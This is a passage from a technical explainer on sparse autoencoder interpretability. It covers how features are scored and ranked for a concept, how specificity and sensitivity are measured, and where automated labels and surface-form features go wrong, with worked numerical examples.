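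Many models also put the same special token at the start of every text. Nothing comes before it, so its activation vector is always the same. Suppose a feature has an activation of 50 on this token and 6 on bridges. Its maximum is then 50 in every text, which hides its response to bridges. The start token also adds 2.5 to the feature's mean in a 20-token text but only 0.5 in a 100-token text, which inflates the mean more for whichever group has shorter texts. Guo and colleagues exclude the first position, which solves both problems.

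The order of averaging and encoding also matters. Averaging a text's activation vectors and running the SAE once on the result takes much less compute than running it on every token, but it gives different feature activations because the encoder sets negative values to zero. Suppose a bridge feature has a bias of −1, and multiplying its encoder weights by the activation vector gives 7 at the token "bridge" and 0 at the other nine tokens of a text. Encoding each token gives an activation of 6 at "bridge" and zero elsewhere, for a mean of 0.6. Averaging the vectors first gives 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which the encoder sets to zero. A feature that is weakly active on every token would be unaffected, so averaging first tends to replace specific features with ones that respond to the text's general style.

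### Scoring the difference

After pooling, each feature has a set of numbers for the texts with the concept and another for the texts without it. Subtracting one average from the other gives the simplest score, but it still favors features with large activations. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing by the spread:

d = (mean with the concept − mean without it) / s.

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much the activations vary within each group. When both groups have the same number of texts, s² is the average of their two variances. By convention, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

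The table compares three invented features on a contrast set about bridges. The last column gives the "scaled difference", a related score explained below.

| Feature | Mean with bridges | Mean without | Pooled spread | Difference | Cohen's d | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 9.0 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| The word "bridge" | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
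| Bridges as a concept | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.90 |

Sorting by activation on the bridge passages puts the comma feature first. Subtracting the activation on other texts moves it to the bottom, but puts the word feature first, with a difference of 4.5 against 3.8 for the concept feature. The concept feature ranks first only when the difference is divided by the spread. The word feature is inactive on bridge passages that use "span" or "crossing" instead of "bridge" and active on texts about the bridge of a nose, so its activations vary a lot within both groups. The concept feature has smaller activations, but they hardly overlap between the two groups.

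A second score, the ROC-AUC, measures this overlap directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept has a higher activation than a randomly chosen text without it. A feature that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect feature scores 1. The score depends only on the order of the activations, so a few extreme values can't dominate it. If the activations in the table followed bell curves with equal spread, the three features would score about 0.53, 0.90 and 0.996.

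Most features are at zero on most texts. This produces many ties, and each tie normally counts as half, which lowers the AUC of narrow features. Suppose a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active on a tenth of the bridge passages and on nothing else. Its AUC is only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Ma and colleagues require an AUC of at least 0.6 and a d of at least 0.3, so they would exclude it.

The firing-frequency ratio treats narrow features more favorably. It ignores how strongly a feature responds and compares how often it is active:

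ratio = (share of texts with the concept + 0.01) / (share of texts without it + 0.01),

where each share counts the texts on which the feature's maximum activation exceeds a threshold. The 0.01, which Ma and colleagues add, prevents division by zero. The Golden Gate Bridge feature has a ratio of 0.11 / 0.01 = 11. A broader feature that is active on 90 percent of bridge passages and 10 percent of the others has a ratio of only 0.91 / 0.11 = 8.3.

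Subtracting the shares reverses this order, giving 0.1 for the narrow feature and 0.8 for the broad one. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) defines a score from information theory that also reverses it. The score measures how much one learns about which group a text came from by checking whether the feature is active. It is about 0.05 bits for the narrow feature and 0.53 for the broad one, out of a possible 1. The ratio is better for finding a feature that rarely responds to anything other than the concept, and the other two measures are better for finding one feature that covers most of the concept.

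The scaled difference in the table comes from *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It is the absolute difference between the two groups' means, divided by the sum of their variances so that a few outliers do not put a feature at the top. The values in the table assume equal variances. Because the score uses the absolute difference, features that are more active when the concept is absent can also score highly.

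The scaled difference divides by variances instead of a standard deviation, so it favors features with small activations, all else being equal. If every activation of the concept feature were ten times larger, its d would still be 3.8, because the difference and the standard deviation would both grow tenfold. But the variances would grow a hundredfold, so the scaled difference would drop from 1.90 to 0.19, below the word feature's 0.36. For this reason, d seems a safer default.

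Zhao and colleagues used the score to choose which features to amplify before computing a direction for steering Llama 3.1 8B. This improved the steering success rate in all 12 comparisons, by 2 to 16 percentage points. Some of the improvement may be luck, because they tried many combinations of settings and tested each concept on only 50 prompts.

### Separation scores and a filter on general text

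Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) combined several of these ideas in *Do I Know This Entity?* to search for features that show whether a model recognizes a name. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked Google's Gemma 2 models about each one's attributes. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

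They read the activations at the last token of each name, where the model has processed the whole name, instead of pooling. A feature's separation score for known names is the share of known names that activate it minus the share of unknown names that do. The score for unknown names reverses the subtraction.

They computed this score separately for the four kinds of name and kept the lowest. For example, a feature that scores 0.9 on players, films and cities but 0.1 on songs gets 0.1, while one that scores 0.6 on all four gets 0.6. A feature for famous basketball players therefore can't rank first, however well it separates players. The best features by this measure were in the middle layers, which are also the layers usually chosen for abstract concepts.

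The contrast set contained only names, so it couldn't show what a feature does on other text. The researchers therefore excluded every feature that was active on more than 2 percent of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of general text. This check takes little compute and works with any of the scores above, but it would also remove the right feature for a concept that is present in more than 2 percent of ordinary text.

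### The best of 65,000

One feature in a dictionary would score highest for bridges even if none of them had anything to do with bridges. Suppose we score 65,000 irrelevant features on 50 passages with bridges and 50 without. Chance typically moves each feature's d about √(2/50) = 0.2 away from zero. If the features were independent and their averages followed a bell curve, the highest d would be about 4.3 times that, or 0.86, which is a large effect by convention. With 1,000 passages in each group, it would be about 0.19. SAE features meet these assumptions only roughly, but the calculation shows why a d of 0.8 on a small contrast set is weak evidence.

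Even when top-ranked features do respond to the concept, their scores tend to fall on new texts, because they usually rank that high partly by chance.

One way to reduce false positives is to use a stricter significance test. At a threshold of p = 0.01, about 650 of 65,000 irrelevant features would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which Ma and colleagues apply, divides the threshold by the number of features tested. For 65,000 features, this lowers it to about 1 in 6.5 million. The correction makes even one false discovery unlikely, but it can also reject features with a real but modest response to the concept.

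Held-out texts are a simpler safeguard. The researcher ranks the features on one part of the contrast set, then recomputes the top features' scores on the rest. If a feature's d falls from 0.86 to nearly zero, it ranked high by chance. Guo and colleagues selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. Ferrando and colleagues searched for features using half of the names in their dataset and reserved 40 percent for testing. The held-out texts should come from different documents than the texts used for ranking, because passages from the same travel guide, for example, share the same quirks. Once someone uses the held-out texts to choose between features, they no longer provide an independent test.

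### Estimating how many discoveries are false

Knockoffs are a statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries in a list. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to SAE features. The method creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of each feature. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the originals do, but they are generated without using the labels. A regression then predicts the label from the originals and the copies together, and each feature gets the score

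W = |weight of the original| − |weight of its copy|.

If a feature is useless for predicting the label, its copy is just as likely to get the larger weight, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless ones have W above t. The method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

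where q is the acceptable share of false discoveries.

Enkhbayar tested this on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 of 512 features passed. By the formula, at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower, since 12 would have given 13/129, just over 0.1.

The procedure limits the average share of false discoveries to 10 percent over many repetitions, so any one list may contain more. Enkhbayar reports only one run and describes the result as at most 10 percent false discoveries among the 129 features, which is a stronger claim than the guarantee supports. The guarantee also requires knowing how the features' activations are distributed. Enkhbayar approximated the distributions with bell curves, which fit poorly when a feature is usually at zero.

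A more practical problem is that the method needs more texts than features. Enkhbayar therefore tested only the 512 of 32,768 features with the highest average activation. This selection favors features that are active often, and the top-ranked one was active on 74 percent of the sentences. A feature for a rare concept would probably have been excluded before the test.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75 percent of the 512 features are noise or spurious correlations. This does not follow, because the regression measures what a feature adds to the others, and a genuine sentiment feature can fail if a similar one already provides the same information. For most searches, held-out texts are probably better, since they work with any score and don't require discarding nearly all of the dictionary first.

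### What the ranking inherits from the contrast set

None of these safeguards would remove the comma feature in the travel-guide example, because commas do predict bridges in that collection. The feature would get a high d, pass the Bonferroni correction and do just as well on held-out passages from other guides. It could also pass the knockoff test, because its copy wouldn't predict the label. Collecting more passages of the same kind would only make the result more certain.

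The choice of texts can matter much more than the choice of score. Ma and colleagues looked for features related to reasoning by comparing step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems with general web text. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, ranking by d, AUC and frequency ratio gave largely the same top 100. But when they kept d as the score and replaced the solutions with worked answers to general questions, only 16 of the 100 features stayed the same. They report this comparison for six combinations of model and layer, and the overlap ranged from 11 to 32 features. Many of the features on each list must therefore reflect something particular to one dataset, such as its subject or style.

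The ranking also depends on the texts without the concept. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for transit infrastructure that responds to bridges, tunnels, ferries and trains. If the chosen concept is bridges and the negative texts are all recipes, this feature will score as well as one for bridges alone. Adding negative texts about tunnels and ferries would separate the two.

A better contrast set keeps everything the same except the concept. Morise wanted to distinguish seven kinds of question, such as those about causes, consequences or evidence. A language model wrote questions of every kind about the same 1,000 debate topics, using two prompts, one of which asked for varied wording. For the scaled difference, Morise compared each kind with the other six combined. Because all the texts were short questions about the same topics, subject, length and format can't explain a feature's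 score. Some differences in wording remain, since a question about criteria is likely to contain the word "criteria".

Labels can introduce errors too. In the study of known and unknown names, a model could correctly guess two attributes of a name it didn't recognize, and the name would be mislabeled as known. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked their features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and the features for known names were active less often. These labels came from release dates instead of the model's answers, so lucky guesses can't explain the result.

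The top-ranked features can also reveal a flaw in the comparison that the researcher missed. If three of the first ten features respond to commas, the two groups of texts probably differ in punctuation, and the researcher can correct that and rank again. This fits the conclusion Peng and colleagues draw from existing evaluations, that the main strength of SAEs is finding concepts nobody thought to specify, and that they often do worse than simple methods at detecting a concept chosen in advance.

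## Specificity and sensitivity

A candidate feature for bridges can fail in two ways. It can be active on text that has nothing to do with bridges, and it can stay off when a bridge comes up. Specificity measures the first failure and sensitivity the second:

specificity = (active tokens with the concept) / (all active tokens)

sensitivity = (active tokens with the concept) / (all tokens with the concept)

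Here, an active token is one on which the feature is active. Machine learning researchers call specificity "precision" and sensitivity "recall". In medical statistics, "specificity" means the share of healthy people who test negative, and confusing the two meanings can make a poor feature look excellent.

A feature can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A feature active only at mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge is perfectly specific to bridges but misses nearly all mentions of bridges. A feature active on every token has a sensitivity of 100 percent for any concept, but its specificity is the share of tokens with that concept.

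Sensitivity also depends on what counts as one case. If a 100-token passage is about a bridge and the feature is active on two of its tokens, its sensitivity on that passage is 2 percent when each token is a case and 100 percent when the whole passage is one case.

### Base rates

Suppose a concept is present on 0.1 percent of tokens, and a feature is active on 90 percent of those tokens and 0.5 percent of all others. About 85 percent of the tokens where the feature is active then lack the concept, even though both activation rates look good.

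| One million tokens of | Active, concept present | Active, concept absent | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 900 of 1,000 | 4,995 of 999,000 | 15.3% |
| A balanced test set | 450,000 of 500,000 | 2,500 of 500,000 | 99.4% |

The feature behaves the same way in both rows. In ordinary text, tokens without the concept are 999 times as common as tokens with it, so even a small error rate produces more false activations than true ones. In general, if p is the share of tokens with the concept, s is the sensitivity and r is the share of other tokens on which the feature is active, then

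specificity = ps / (ps + (1 − p)r).

Specificity on ordinary text would reach 90 percent only if r fell from 0.5 percent to 0.01 percent. A small test set can't confirm a rate that low. With 1,000 tokens that lack the concept, the most likely result is no false activations, whether r is 0.01 percent or 0.05 percent. But specificity on ordinary text would be 90 percent at the lower rate and 64 percent at the higher one.

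Contrast sets are often balanced, so a high rank is weak evidence of specificity on ordinary text. A better test is to run the feature on ordinary text, sample the tokens on which it is active, and check how many have the concept. Sensitivity is measured only on tokens with the concept, so this balance doesn't affect it, but the sample of those tokens must be representative.

### The Arabic-script feature

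Measuring either quantity over millions of tokens requires an automatic way to tell where the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues therefore started with concepts that a simple program can recognize. One feature of their one-layer model responds to Arabic script, which is used for Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, among other languages. The script has its own ranges in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. This let the researchers compute a score for each piece of text s:

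log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)).

The numerator is the probability of the text given that it is in Arabic script, and the denominator is its probability in the dataset as a whole. A positive score means the text is more typical of Arabic script than of the dataset. The score is a proxy for the concept.

Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. The odds of Arabic script are about 1 to 770 for a random token and 4.3 to 1 for an active one, so the feature is about 3,300 times as likely to be active on a token in Arabic script as on any other token. On a test set with equal numbers of Arabic-script and other tokens, almost all the active tokens would be in Arabic script.

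The feature was much more specific when it was strongly active. Arabic script accounted for 98 percent of the tokens with an activation above 5, but only 25 percent of those on which the feature was barely active. That is still almost 200 times the base rate, so even the weakest activations are evidence of Arabic script.

The feature did less well on sensitivity. In a random sample of text, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the". Another feature specific to Arabic script was active in exactly those places. Tokenization caused more gaps. When a letter is split into two tokens, the main feature is typically active only on the second, and a different feature is active on the first.

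Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the proxy. Correlation depends on both specificity and sensitivity. For a rare concept and a feature that is either on or off, it is close to the square root of their product, so a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 81 percent would imply a sensitivity of about 68 percent. This estimate is rough because the researchers' correlation also took the strength of the activations into account.

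Proxies can also be wrong. Another feature in the same model responds to DNA sequences written as long strings of A, C, G and T. Its proxy missed sequences that contained spaces, punctuation or missing bases, so some activations that looked false were on actual DNA sequences.

A program can also recognize some patterns that don't depend on particular characters. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active when a word that came before "board" appears again, such as the second "chess" in a text that has already mentioned a "chess board". A simple check for this pattern showed that the feature was highly specific except at its weakest activations. This method is harder to apply to a concept like bridges, because no one has a program that recognizes every passage about them.

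### Grading without a proxy

For concepts like the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues used a language model as the judge. They took roughly 1,000 activations of the bridge feature from the SAE's training data and had Claude 3 Opus grade how well the feature's description fit each one:

- 0: the description is irrelevant to the whole context
- 1: it is only vaguely related to the context, or related to a part far from the active token
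- 2: it is loosely related to the active token, or related to the text near it
- 3: it cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature

The sample contains only text on which the feature was active, so it reflects the concept's real base rate. If the feature has many false activations, they will show up in this sample, though a balanced test set could miss them.

Claude judged the strongest activations to be highly consistent with the description. Some weaker ones were on text about other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. A single figure for specificity therefore depends on whether a loosely related passage (grade 2) counts as a hit. The researchers checked some grades by hand. They also chose the bridge feature and three others for being easy to interpret, so these results don't show how specific a typical feature is. When they applied the rubric to randomly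 chosen features and neurons, the features were still significantly more specific than the neurons.

### Why weak activations drift off topic

Specificity falls as activations get weaker, as measured by both the proxies and the rubric. Templeton and colleagues list possible causes, each of which suggests a different check.

Weak activations aren't necessarily a fault in the feature. The strength of an activation may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, in which case weak activations should occur mostly on ambiguous passages, such as one that mentions a red bridge without naming it. Strength may instead represent how central an example is to the concept, as when the bridge feature responds faintly to other San Francisco landmarks.

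The label could also be slightly wrong. If the weak activations have something in common with the strong ones, a better label would cover both. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one feature's strongest activations were about nuclear weapons, and its weaker ones seemed to be about international conflict more broadly. Another feature's strongest activations were about the Space Shuttle. Its weaker ones included "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space and "enterprise" in the name of an aircraft carrier, which is also the name of a Space Shuttle. The label "Space Shuttle" describes the strongest activations well, but the feature also seems to respond to these words when they refer to something else.

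The remaining explanations are errors in the SAE and interference between overlapping directions in the model. Retraining the SAE on the same model can help tell these apart, because SAE errors may change but interference in the model should not. Bricken and colleagues instead trained a second model from a different random starting point and gave it its own SAE. They again found an Arabic-script feature, and this one was more specific at low activations. The first feature's weak activations on other text were therefore not inevitable, but because both the model and the SAE had changed, the comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

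Weak activations may not matter much for the model's output. In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the next-token scores is nearly proportional to its activation, so small activations have small effects. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that there is no conclusive argument that this holds in larger models. They also found that most of the Arabic feature's total activation came from Arabic text.

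When a feature is used to detect a concept, weak activations matter unless the researcher sets a threshold. Counting the Arabic feature as active only above 5 raises its specificity from 81 to 98 percent, but misses any Arabic text that activates it less strongly. A specificity figure means little without the threshold and the sensitivity at that threshold.

### Automated labels and their scores

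Grading requires a description of the feature, and for most features another language model writes it. To test the description, researchers give it to a model that has not seen the feature's activations, and that model predicts the activations on held-out text. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the description scores. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus for both steps on 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features scored significantly higher on average.

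Predicting an activation value for every token takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use yes-or-no questions instead. In one method available on Neuronpedia, a model is given the feature's label and texts with some tokens highlighted, and predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. The active examples span several activation levels, and the inactive ones have random tokens highlighted.

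Random inactive examples make this test too easy. Suppose a feature responds only to suspension bridges, but its label is "bridges". The random examples will be about recipes, football and tax law, and the judge will correctly reject all of them. The label gets an excellent score even though the feature stays off for most bridges. In these scores, the label serves as a detector of the feature's activity. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools for labeling features, notes that such scores are biased toward recall and that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. Even the single-token features from the model with shuffled weights would be easy to label and could score well.

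Harder counterexamples fix part of the problem. EleutherAI proposes taking them from features with similar directions. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) instead takes them from features that tend to be active on the same texts. A judge sees one feature's label and must distinguish texts that activate that feature from texts that activate a similar one. If the label is "plural nouns" and both features respond to plural nouns, the score is about 0.5, which is chance, however well the label predicts either feature on its own. With eight similar features and four texts for each, this takes about 32 times as much compute as a simple score.

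Another test is to write new texts that fit the label and check whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two features that did not activate on texts written from their labels. One was labeled as responding to web development instructions, and the other to third-person singular verbs. The "verb" feature turned out to respond to the word "Hates" in film titles, and texts written from that description activated it more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia. Both cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such failures are. The test can also miss some of the texts a label covers. EleutherAI points out that a model asked for texts that fit the label "stop" might write "don't stop" every time and never try "won't stop".

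### Labels from the strongest examples

A label based only on a feature's strongest activations will make the feature look more specific than it is. For the Arabic feature, nearly all of those activations would be on Arabic script, so someone who saw only them would not learn that 19 percent of the tokens it activates on are something else.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) described a more extreme version of this before SAEs were in use. It examined neurons and other directions in BERT, a language model from 2018. In one dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 seemed related to song titles. In a set of 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the sentences that activated it most had nothing to do with song titles. Many neurons showed a clear pattern within each dataset, but the pattern changed from one dataset to the next.

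A direction that overlaps with several concepts would produce this illusion. Different datasets contain strong examples of different concepts, and those examples fill the top of the list. The ten strongest of 58,645 sentences are less than 0.02 percent of the total, so they can easily share a pattern that the rest lack. SAE features should be less prone to this than neurons, because training encourages the SAE to separate concepts, but the remedy is the same. The BERT study recommends testing on several datasets. For SAE features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes guidelines for writing labels that hold for a broader range of activating texts.

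Labels can also be too broad, which makes specificity misleadingly high. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature is labeled "landmarks", its weak activations on Alcatraz count as correct, so its specificity rises even though the feature hasn't changed. Its sensitivity drops sharply, because it stays off for the Eiffel Tower. Anyone who reports only specificity will therefore tend to prefer the broader label.

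*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) found that automated labels are often too broad and fail to account for features that respond to several unrelated things. Its method looks for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, since these are the most likely to prove a label wrong. For a feature labeled "bridges", this would mean testing the label on sentences about tunnels, ferries and dental bridges rather than recipes. The method also splits a label into components and revises it repeatedly, which improved the labels.

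### Measuring sensitivity on real text

Templeton and colleagues tested the sensitivity of their features only briefly, partly because it is hard to generate an unbiased set of texts about a concept. In a 2024 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Jermyn and Batson filtered existing text instead. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for relevance. They then checked whether the feature was active anywhere in each snippet rated 9 or 10.

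There were too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to draw conclusions about that feature. The other three features, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, were inactive in most of the snippets about their concepts. The brain sciences feature was inactive throughout a passage about the growth of nerve fibers, and the tourist attractions feature was inactive in a passage about Angkor Wat. Other features were more sensitive, but often less specific. The most sensitive feature for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, whether or not the experiments involved the brain.

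Some of these gaps probably come from imprecise labels. The strongest examples of the brain sciences feature are mostly people discussing neuroscience books and courses, while the passage on nerve fibers reads like a research article. "Discussions of neuroscience books" might have been a better label, and the feature could be quite sensitive by that standard. The researchers also found other features that were active where the main one was not, including one that tends to respond near the word "brain". As with Arabic script, the SAE seems to split the concept across several related features, so one feature's sensitivity doesn't show how well the whole dictionary captures the concept. Even so, the researchers could not account for every clear instance with a set of interpretable features.

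### Measuring sensitivity without a label

If a feature doesn't activate on texts that match its label, the feature may be unreliable, or the label may be too broad. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid this ambiguity by testing the feature without its label. They collect 15 short texts that activate a feature, mostly those that activate it most strongly, and have GPT-4.1-mini write 10 new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. When they added automated labels to the prompt in early tests, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

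They applied this to an SAE with about a million features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. But among the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. Chance doesn't explain this, because if every feature had a true sensitivity of 90 percent and the ten texts were independent, only about two of the 1,347 would be active on half or fewer.

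The new texts might have been poor imitations, so human judges compared some of them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79 percent of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent of the texts that had activated it. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the features rather than the texts, and one known cause is absorption.

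Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, at 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The same trend appeared in smaller SAEs of seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. All these averages are probably too high, because the method excludes features that are active fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and those that need more context than a short excerpt provides. In the million-feature SAEs, these filters removed 79 percent of the sampled features.

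### How a fixed number of active features affects sensitivity

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, took texts on which a feature was active, reworded them without changing the meaning, and measured how often the feature stayed active. To separate the effect of k from that of width, they trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of k, three times each.

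| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| k | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Sensitivity of rare features, averaged over widths | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width | 3,072 | 6,144 | 12,288 |
| Sensitivity of rare features, averaged over k | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features by almost 15 percentage points, while width made little difference. In the widest SAEs, the same change in k reduced the reconstruction error from 1.35 to 0.89. Someone choosing an SAE by reconstruction error would therefore pick the one whose rare features are least sensitive.

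Huang and colleagues trace the loss to the cutoff between the last feature the SAE keeps and the first one it drops. With k = 32, these two features' scores were less than 0.01 apart in about 10 percent of the examples. With k = 128, the share rose to 54 percent, so a slight change in wording could easily reverse their order. One rare feature that ranked 128th, just 0.022 above the cutoff, fell to 155th after a paraphrase and turned off. Across all active features, those closest to the cutoff turned off 94.1 percent of the time and those farthest from it 0.6 percent.

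They then added a training penalty for when a feature active on the original text falls behind its closest competitors on the paraphrase. On 1,712 new pairs of texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The gain was smaller on a Qwen model (0.929 to 0.946), and there was none on Gemma 2 9B.

Losing some of the activations may be correct, because a feature for a particular word should turn off when a paraphrase removes the word. The researchers also averaged each text's activation vectors before running the SAE, which can hide a feature that is active on only one or two tokens. "Rare" here means a firing rate between 0.5 and 5 percent. The researchers had too little data on rarer features, but many concepts, including Arabic script in the earlier example, are that rare.

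These results conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity falls with width and rises with L0. The difference may come from averaging over all features instead of only rare ones, from running the SAE on individual tokens, or from using new texts that follow the same pattern instead of paraphrases. So one can't rely on any setting of width or L0 to produce sensitive features. It is easier to test a candidate feature's sensitivity directly, by rewording a few dozen passages that activate it and counting how often it stays active.

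## Features that respond to punctuation, syntax or single words

A token, phrase, punctuation mark or local pattern of syntax fully explains when a surface-form feature is active. The earlier features for commas and for the word "bridge" are examples. Rewording a passage about a bridge can turn off a feature that seemed to respond to bridges, because the feature was responding to a word that the rewording removed.

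Real dictionaries contain many features that respond to punctuation, syntax or single words. On Neuronpedia, a feature from an early layer of GPT-2 small is labeled "punctuation, specifically periods" and is active on 0.7 percent of tokens. If the average sentence has 25 tokens, about 4 percent of tokens are full stops, so the feature probably responds to fewer than a fifth of them and is more specific than its label suggests.

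In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), Marcílio-Jr and Eler had a language model label all 36,864 features of an SAE for SmolLM2, a small open model. One feature responds to full stops and ellipses at the ends of sentences, another to dashes and list markers, and another to verbs like "click" in software instructions. At least six respond to the arrows, bullets and similar symbols that introduce menu items and headings. The labels are based on the 16 examples that activate each feature most strongly, so they may not fit its weaker activations. A common word can also have many features. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists 15 for the word "the" in one layer of a public Matryoshka SAE.

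### Why reconstruction rewards them

An SAE's loss is an average over tokens, so a common token affects it more than a rare concept does. Suppose commas make up 5 percent of a million tokens, and a comma feature reduces the squared error by 10 at each comma. The total reduction is 500,000. A feature for bridges that reduces the error by 30 on each of 100 tokens lowers the total by only 3,000. Even a feature for a minor variation, such as commas inside lists, would lower it by 10,000 if it reduced the error by 1 on each of 10,000 tokens. This may be why a dictionary can have 15 features for "the" and none for a rare subject.

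Single tokens are also easy to reconstruct. The residual stream starts from the token's embedding, which is the same wherever the token appears, so one direction can capture much of it.

A concept that people express in many ways is harder to capture, especially if a regular cue comes with it. Ma and colleagues model the activation vector of a reasoning passage as

h = a·v₁ + b·g.

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that varies between passages. The average squared length of g is 1, spread evenly over k − 1 other directions at right angles to each other and to v₁.

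The L1 penalty from the earlier shrinkage example lowers each activation by 0.2 and removes any below 0.2. If a = b = 1, the cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.8. If g is spread over 100 directions, its typical value along each is 0.1, so the penalty removes nearly all of it. Ma and colleagues prove a bound that implies at most 5.4 percent of g's squared length survives on average. With 400 directions, the limit is below 0.01 percent. The SAE therefore keeps the cue and loses nearly all of g, even though its dictionary contains every direction it needs. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK.

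The calculation assumes that only the cue has its own direction. If the model also had one fixed direction for reasoning, the SAE would keep it as easily as the cue's. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE can keep a cue instead of the concept, but not whether models lack a direction for the concept. Ma and colleagues use it only to motivate their experiments.

### Checks that need only recorded activations

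Some checks for surface-form features need no new texts, only a record of where each feature was active. One is token concentration, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens. All commas count as one token here, because what matters is the entry in the vocabulary. Ma and colleagues also compute the entropy of the activation over tokens. If pᵢ is the share that falls on token i, and the feature is active on n different tokens, the normalized entropy is

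−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n.

It is 0 if one token has all the activation and 1 if every token has an equal share. The table shows both measures for two invented features, assuming each feature's remaining activation is spread evenly over its other tokens.

| | Comma feature | Bridge feature |
|---|---|---|
| Different tokens it is active on | 100 | 400 |
| Share on its strongest token | 80% (the comma) | 20% ("bridge") |
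| Share on its 30 strongest tokens | 86% | 26% |
| Normalized entropy | 0.31 | 0.88 |

For the comma feature, the other 29 tokens each add 20/99 of a percent, so the total is 80 + 29 × 20/99, or about 86 percent. Ma and colleagues count a share above 50 percent as high dependence on tokens. Between 30 and 78 of their top 100 candidates for reasoning features exceeded it, depending on the model, layer and texts. In Gemma 3 4B, features in the middle layers had lower concentration and higher entropy than those in early or late layers, which is another reason to search the middle layers for abstract concepts.

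Both measures can misclassify features. In English text, most of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activation is probably on a few tokens, such as "Golden", "Gate" and "Bridge", so it would look like a surface-form feature. A feature for the first word of every line would look like a concept feature, because it is active on hundreds of different words.

Low concentration also did not rule out simple triggers. At layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, the median candidate from the mathematics solutions had only 27 percent of its activation on its top 30 tokens, but 90 of the 100 candidates responded when Ma and colleagues inserted a few of each candidate's own top tokens into ordinary text. One reason may be that they ranked tokens by average activation, so a token that appears once with a strong activation outranks a common token that contributes far more in total.

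Another check looks at word classes. Raw counts are hard to interpret, because some classes are much more common than others. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, correct for this with the ratio

(share of active tokens in the class) / (share of all tokens in the class).

Dividing a token type's share of a feature's active tokens by its share of the text shows how strongly the feature prefers that type. If punctuation makes up 12 percent of the text but 30 percent of the active tokens, the ratio is 2.5. If nouns make up 25 percent of the text and 30 percent of the active tokens, it is only 1.2. Luo and colleagues compute this ratio for groups of features, but it also works for a single feature. It can reveal a preference for punctuation, but not whether a feature that prefers nouns responds to a particular word or to a topic.

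A language model can make that judgment by reading the texts. In *Beyond Token Scale*, the judge sees ten texts that strongly activate a feature, each from a different document, without knowing which SAE the feature comes from. It then assigns one of three levels:

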